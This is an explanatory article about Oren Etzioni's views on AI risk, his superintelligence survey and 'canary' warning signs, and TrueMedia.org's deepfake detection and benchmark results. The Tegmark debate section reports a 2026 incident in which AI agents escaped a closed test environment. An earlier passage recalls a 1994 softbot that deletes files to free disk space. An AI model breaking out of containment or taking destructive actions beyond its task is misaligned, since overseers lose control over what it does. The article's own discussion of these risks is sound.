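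$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

$E$ is the computation needed to run the model on one example, $D$ is the size of the training set, and $H$ is the number of training runs researchers make to find good settings. If a team doubles its data and tries ten times as many settings, the total computation rises twentyfold. Papers usually reported only the best run, so readers often could not tell what $H$ was.

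"Green AI" favored counting operations over measuring electricity or carbon, which depend on the hardware and the local power supply. Operation counts can be compared across laboratories, but, as the paper acknowledged, they leave out the energy a computer uses to move data. In one of its examples, an image classifier needed about 35% more operations than its predecessor to gain half a percentage point of accuracy.

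### The 2014 essay and the 2016 survey

Early on, Etzioni used his public platform at AI2 to argue against fear of AI. Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* described countering that fear as one of the institute's purposes.

In December 2014, after Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned about AI, Etzioni published *AI Won't Exterminate Us – It Will Empower Us*. He argued mainly that people confuse intelligence with autonomy, and that being good at a task does not give a computer its own goals or a will of its own. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quoted him as saying that fearing AI will pursue its own purposes is "like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations". He also pointed out that no program could yet pass a fourth-grade science test. In an October 2017 lecture, he still called AlphaGo, the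 program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, a "fancy calculator".

Etzioni's own institute refuted his point about school tests in less than five years. His point about autonomy has held up better, but it addresses only one version of the worry about AI risk.

Etzioni doubted that the surveys of researchers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence* reflected informed opinion. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are senior researchers. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

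| Answer | Period | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | to March 2026 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 2026 to 2041 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | after March 2041 | 67.5% |
| Never | | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of the respondents saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon. *MIT Technology Review* ran his article under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

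In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat in his survey. Bostrom did ask in his survey of highly cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell was one of the Fellows who had told Etzioni "more than 25 years", but he was still worried. Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being close. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the dangers of climate change that lie decades ahead.

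They also warned that a system more intelligent than its designers could do great and irreversible damage while pursuing the objective they gave it, even without malice or a will of its own. The calculator comparison does not address this risk. Etzioni had raised a small version of the problem in 1994, with the softbot that deletes files to free disk space.

Etzioni's published reply was gracious but short. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that AI risk should be judged by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not address their objection that his data were about timing rather than danger. Dafoe and Russell were right on that point, and the survey could not support the headline.

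The survey's forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. Its ten-year period ended in March 2026, and none of the 80 Fellows had expected superintelligence by then. Today's best systems beat most experts in parts of mathematics and programming, but they still fall short of skilled people in much ordinary professional work, so they do not meet Bostrom's definition. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade. If he is right, and means superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, it will arrive in the survey's next period, which only six of the Fellows chose.

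### Rules, an oath and four canaries

Etzioni's doubts about superintelligence did not make him an opponent of regulation. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a *New York Times* article of September 2017, he proposed three rules:

1. An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to the person operating it.
2. It must make clear that it is not human.
3. It must not keep or disclose confidential information without permission from the source of that information.

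Under the first rule, someone whose AI program breaks the law is responsible, even if they didn't understand what it would do. The second was aimed partly at automated accounts that spread disinformation, a subject he later returned to with TrueMedia.org. California passed a much narrower disclosure law in 2018, which covers bots that try to sell something or influence a vote.

These rules deal with harm that a court can trace to somebody. They are less useful against an accident so large that nobody could pay for the damage, which was the danger Musk and Bostrom had in mind. Etzioni thought that danger was remote, and he wanted governments to regulate uses of AI without slowing research.

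In March 2018 he published an oath for people who build AI, modelled on the one doctors take. The idea came from a book by two Microsoft executives, Brad Smith and Harry Shum. Those who swear it promise to respect privacy, to consider whether their work is unfair or increases inequality, to take special care in matters of life and death, and to build AI that works with people rather than replacing them. AI developers have no equivalent of the licensing boards that can end a doctor's career, so the oath would depend on developers choosing to keep it.

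By 2020 Etzioni was asking what would show that human-level AI was getting close, which was a better question than the one he had asked the Fellows. His essay *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* named four developments that could give early warning, as canaries once warned coal miners of bad air. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied to it line by line in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know..."*.

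Etzioni's first canary was AI that formulates its own learning problems. For example, a person who wants to drive decides to take lessons, notices that they are weak at parking, practises it and works out what went wrong. Etzioni wrote that machines could not do any of this, and even the critic did not expect it within ten years. AI agents now do much of it. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) presented an early example, a system that proposed machine learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and wrote up the results. The main remaining gap is that a person still usually supplies the goal. Most models also stop learning from experience once their training ends, although they can keep notes.

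Self-driving cars were Etzioni's second canary, and he set the bar at human-level driving. Waymo's taxis now carry paying passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found far fewer crashes that caused injuries. The cars have therefore met Etzioni's standard, but only in places that the company has mapped and tested, whereas a competent human can also drive in an unfamiliar town.

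For the third, an AI doctor, Etzioni required abilities close to a human doctor's across a wide range of tasks and unexpected situations. Google researchers tested some of these abilities in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025). Actors playing patients consulted either an AI system or a primary care doctor by text chat, and specialists rated the AI higher on 30 of 32 measures. However, doctors don't normally see patients by text chat, and the test didn't include physical examinations, emergencies or long-term care. AI can now do much of the talking and reasoning in medicine, but it can't yet do everything a doctor does.

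The fourth canary was a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. He wrote that a program that can't tell what "it" refers to is hardly about to take over the world. Current chatbots handle the trophy question easily and can discuss almost anything at length. On any reasonable reading of his test, chatbots passed it within about three years of the essay.

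One of the four canaries has clearly collapsed and the other three are in poor condition, which by Etzioni's own standard is a serious warning. He had expected "ample time" after a canary's collapse to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic thought this contradicted the rest of the essay, because if a canary collapses only when AI has become very general, human-level AI may follow soon after, possibly before the safety work is finished.

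Etzioni objected that early preparation resembled Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty justifies acting on a tiny probability. The critic replied that the probability was not tiny, and that people buy fire insurance even though a fire is less likely. That reply has held up better than Etzioni's essay. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress because AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*). Other researchers have kept Etzioni's canary metaphor and tried to make it more systematic. *Artificial Canaries* presents a method for identifying, in advance, warning signs of high-level machine intelligence and of AI uses that could undermine democracy.

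### The debate with Max Tegmark

Etzioni has remained concerned with nearer problems. In an August 2026 column, *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (Etzioni, 2026), he agreed with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base that pays for the safety net, but thought two of Gates's three remedies would fail.

The following month Etzioni was drawn into the larger debate over whether AI could cause human extinction. After Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, some at 10% or 20% and some far higher, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In October, in a video for the *New York Post*, Etzioni debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whose Future of Life Institute had called for a prohibition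 on developing superintelligence.

Etzioni and Max Tegmark agreed on more than their reputations would suggest. *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026) reports that both said companies cannot regulate themselves and that an AI system should get only the access it needs for its task. The first point was not a major concession for Etzioni, who had been proposing legal rules since 2017. The second is a familiar principle in computer security, and it makes sense whether the danger comes from a system's behaviour or from the carelessness of the people running it.

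They disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error explained an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents escaped from a closed test environment. Human error fits what Etzioni has argued since 2014, that software does not acquire a will of its own. But both explanations can be true. People may have built a weak enclosure, and the agents may still have found a way out that nobody had asked them to look for. Ordinary security work can fix the problem if it was only the enclosure, but if the agents' behaviour was part of it, the next enclosure has to hold against a more capable system that is also looking for a way out.

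## TrueMedia.org and the detection of political deepfakes

Fake political media was one of the near-term dangers that worried Etzioni, and in 2024 he ran an organisation to fight it. The idea came from a small meeting President Biden held with AI experts in the summer of 2023. Etzioni left it with "a very serious concern" about AI-generated content spreading through social media. He estimated that about two billion people would vote in 2024, often in close elections. Price (2024) records in *Q&A* that he began to wonder whether deepfakes could sway voters or put them off voting altogether.

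He announced TrueMedia.org in January 2024, predicting "a tsunami of disinformation" in that year's election because the cost of making deceptive media with AI had fallen sharply. Robocalls imitating Biden's voice had just told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Etzioni told GeekWire that anybody could now do this sort of thing, which had once been possible only for governments.

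Uber co-founder Garrett Camp paid for TrueMedia.org through his foundation, Camp.org. Etzioni gave up his seat on AI2's board to run it, and AI2's chief operating officer, James Allard, left to lead operations. The staff grew to about 15. The detection tool opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the public on September 18, seven weeks before the US election. Etzioni told GeekWire that he would judge the project by how accurate its assessments were during the election and how much difference they made.

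### How the tool checked a clip

Suppose a reporter finds a video on X in which a candidate seems to admit to a crime. The reporter can submit it to TrueMedia.org by pasting the link into its website, uploading the file, or tagging the organisation's bot on X.

The picture and the soundtrack need separate checks, since a forger can put a cloned voice over genuine footage. TrueMedia.org ran several detectors, some of its own and others from partner companies such as Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity. It combined their results into one verdict on how likely it was that AI had made or altered the clip, and gave an explanation. This took about a minute. The organisation also employed human analysts to verify results who, unlike the detectors, could look for the original footage or find out whether a candidate had really said the words in the clip.

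The verdict covered only whether AI had been used, so a genuine video with a misleading caption, or one in which the speaker was lying, would still count as real.

*TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024) lists some of the fakes the organisation had identified. One was an image of Secret Service agents smiling during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Another was an audio clip, broadcast by Russian state media, in which a senior Ukrainian official appeared to take credit for the March 2024 attack on a concert hall near Moscow.

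### Deepfake-Eval-2024

The submissions gave Etzioni's team a large, varied sample of what was actually circulating, which deepfake researchers had lacked. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turned part of it into a public test for detectors. Etzioni was the last of the paper's thirteen authors. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Users of TrueMedia.org or of social media had flagged every item as possibly AI-made, so both the fakes and the genuine items tend to be hard to judge.

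Three experienced labellers and four research interns labelled the items. They looked for the original source, read fact-checkers' reports, and examined each item for signs such as merged fingers or lips that didn't quite match the sound. They labelled an item fake if any part of it came from AI. If they couldn't decide, they marked it "unknown" and left it out, which probably made the test somewhat easier.

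Audio needed another rule because a cloned voice can be impossible to tell from a good impersonator's. When the sources did not establish whether a clip was fake, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors rated it as probably fake. A convincing clone that the detectors missed could therefore be labelled "unknown" and dropped from the test. This favours existing detectors, since such detectors had already caught many of the fakes that remained. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think it probably explains why commercial detectors did so well on audio.

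They first tested open-source detectors, three for each medium, and compared each one's results with its score on the data its creators had used. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. They then retrained each detector on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the other 40%.

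| Detector | Medium | AUC on original tests | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 75% |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 53% |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 84% |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 82% |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 86% |
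| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 63% |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 61% |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 or 0.55 | 69% or 58% |

DistilDIRE, which Etzioni had helped create, and other detectors that had been nearly perfect on academic data did little better than guessing on real submissions.

The paper's text and tables disagree in places. The text gives average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The rows above support the audio and image figures, but show a fall of about 41% for video. The text also gives 0.58 as the highest AUC of any open-source detector, although GenConViT scored 0.63. These errors don't change the conclusion. Guessing scores 0.5, so a 50% fall would reduce even a perfect detector to chance.

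Retraining helped the audio detectors most. For video, the text reports an average improvement of 57.6%, but the rows of the table average about 27%. For the image detector NPR, the main table and the supplement give different results, both shown above. The lower pair is probably right, because the text puts the best accuracy on images at 63%. UFD reached that accuracy by labeling every image fake in a collection where 61% of the images were fake, so the figure doesn't show that it could tell real images from fake ones.

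The training and test items also came from the same year and the same sources, so the gains are weak evidence of how well a retrained detector would perform on the next year's fakes.

Some of the failures had recognisable causes. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that a fake is fake throughout and that the face has been altered. After retraining, they were still about 17 percentage points less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and 35 points less accurate when something other than a face had been altered. Background music, which is often added to deepfakes, cut the accuracy of the audio detectors by 18 points. Many other errors had no cause that a person could see or hear.

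The team also tested 22 commercial detectors from seven companies that had worked with TrueMedia.org. Its contracts did not allow it to reveal each company's scores. These are the best results for each medium. Precision is the share of flagged items that were fake, and recall is the share of fakes the detector flagged.

| Medium | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 0.79 | 77% | 77% |
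| Audio | 89% | 0.93 | 89% | 84% |
| Images | 82% | 0.90 | 99% | 71% |

The supplement lists another image detector with higher accuracy, 86%, but a lower AUC. The runner-up on video managed only 66% accuracy.

About half the videos in the test were fake, which makes the video result look more useful than it would be in most newsrooms. The precision and recall figures imply that the best detector wrongly flagged about 21% of genuine videos. If a newsroom checked 1,000 videos and 100 were fake, the detector would catch 77 of them and raise almost 190 false alarms, so roughly seven in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

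### The claim of 90% accuracy

In September 2024, Etzioni said of TrueMedia.org, "We consistently have over 90% accuracy," and added that this still meant plenty of errors. Yet none of the commercial detectors his team tested a few months later reached 90%.

Both statements can be true because they describe different things. Etzioni described a service that combined many detectors and employed people to verify results, whereas the study scored each detector separately. Combining detectors can help if they make different mistakes. The mix of items may also have differed. The study kept only images and videos with realistic human faces, and Etzioni did not say which items his figure covered or who had decided the right answers.

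The study gives no score for TrueMedia.org's combined verdict, so the only source for the claim of over 90% is Etzioni himself.

Chandra and colleagues also compared the detectors with people, and put the accuracy of human analysts at 90% or more. They based this estimate on a review by the team's leader, who checked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of those for video, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images. Agreement can overstate accuracy, because two people can make the same mistake. The comparison was also uneven, since the analysts could search the web for the original and the detectors could not. The result is a good reason to keep people in the process, but it does not show that they are better than the software at judging the media alone.

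### Newer results

Detectors' scores on this test have risen only slightly since 2024. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector made by their company, BitMind. It learns from an open competition that rewards some participants for making fakes that fool current detectors and others for catching them. On the images, it had an AUC of 0.915 and an accuracy of 85.8%. The best commercial AUC in 2024 was 0.90, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

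Its AUC on video was 0.822, compared with 0.79 for the best commercial detector in the original study. But its accuracy was lower, at 73.0% compared with 78%, because it caught only 224 of 385 fakes at its normal setting. The comparison is approximate because BitMind used 814 clips, about 40% of the collection's videos.

Miyachi and Uys also report that when the detector is limited to wrongly flagging at most 1% of genuine items, a sensible limit for a platform that checks millions of posts, it detects 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. To their credit, they published these results about their own product. These figures are more useful than the AUCs to anyone considering such a tool.

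BitMind did not test audio. The collection's audio is also getting old. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that neither Deepfake-Eval-2024 nor the other standard collections contain speech from several of the newest voice generators. A detector that scores well on the 2024 fakes may therefore miss fakes made in 2026.

### Closure and the forecast

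TrueMedia.org announced on January 7, 2025 that it was closing its detector, and access ended on January 13. By then it had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips in less than a year, according to *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), which declared the mission accomplished. The figure is evidence that people used the tool, but it doesn't measure whether the tool changed what voters believed, which was the second of Etzioni's own tests.

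Etzioni has admitted that his forecast was wrong for 2024, while warning that the danger remains. PolitiFact likewise concluded that AI had not played an outsized role in spreading misinformation about the election. Much of what went viral was "cheap fakes", genuine recordings edited deceptively without AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* cites a count by the News Literacy Project in which cheap fakes outnumbered AI-generated content seven to one. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. Etzioni's team had built its tool to detect AI, so even a perfect version would have missed most of this deceptive content.

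AI also caused trouble by giving politicians an excuse to dismiss real events as fake. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes how Trump said that a genuine crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated. In principle, a detector can help defend real footage against such claims, but if it wrongly flags a fifth of genuine videos, it can also produce evidence for them.

On January 27, 2025, TrueMedia.org released its detectors, web application and the code for its X bot under a licence that allows commercial use (*Open source release*, 2025). Etzioni had by then co-founded Vercept. Georgetown University, where one of the study's authors worked, later took over the project, but it is unclear how active the project is now.

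The Deepfake-Eval-2024 collection is still in use. For now, only people who can show that they do research or work on deepfake detection can get access, to keep forgers from practising on it. The team plans to open it in May 2027 to anyone who accepts the terms, and expects the fakes to be long out of date by then.

The released detectors will also be outdated unless somebody has kept retraining them. BitMind's results give an idea of how fast this happens. On clips from recent video generators, its November 2025 detector had an AUC of 0.864, while its April 2026 detector, trained on material from such generators, reached 0.936.

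### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The AI political advertising that Etzioni had predicted arrived two years late. Etzioni (2026) observed in *Etzioni on AI*, a column dated October 25, that it was coming from American campaigns rather than the foreign operatives he had expected.

The column's headline figure, $137 million, comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks campaign advertising. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the group had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by October 11. The group had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads for 2024. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the videos and 88% of the money, and more than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting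 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final total of $187 million.

These totals probably undercount AI use. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, so they will have missed ads in which the AI was hard to notice. The totals also overstate deception, because they include harmless uses such as an AI-made handshake in place of stock footage. The ads they cover are a small part of campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts spending on Senate races alone at $463 million in the two weeks to October 11.

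Some of the ads were plainly deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton ran one in which an AI-generated version of the Democrat, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave.

In 2024 Etzioni told GeekWire that "the first, second and third defense has to be media literacy". The headline of his 2026 column was less hopeful, stating that most voters can't spot the fakes. He now proposes that any ad showing a person who did not agree to it must carry a plain-language label or stay off the air. The rule would apply the kind of disclosure he first called for in 2017 to advertising.

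The rule has a practical advantage over detection because nobody has to work out from the pixels whether an ad is fake; the campaign knows whether it had the person's agreement. The rule would cover the Talarico ad but not the handshake. It would do little about anonymous clips on social media, which have no sponsor to hold responsible and which TrueMedia.org was partly meant to catch.

According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, more than 30 states already had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, but there was no federal law. The state laws most commonly required a disclaimer. The low rate of disclosure in the midterms suggests that these laws either don't cover most AI-made ads or don't work well.

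Labels may also be less effective than Etzioni hopes. In *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure doing something bad may feel worse about that person even if they know the footage is synthetic. Texans could learn from a label that Talarico never gave the speech, but if O'Connor is right, some would still think less of him for it.
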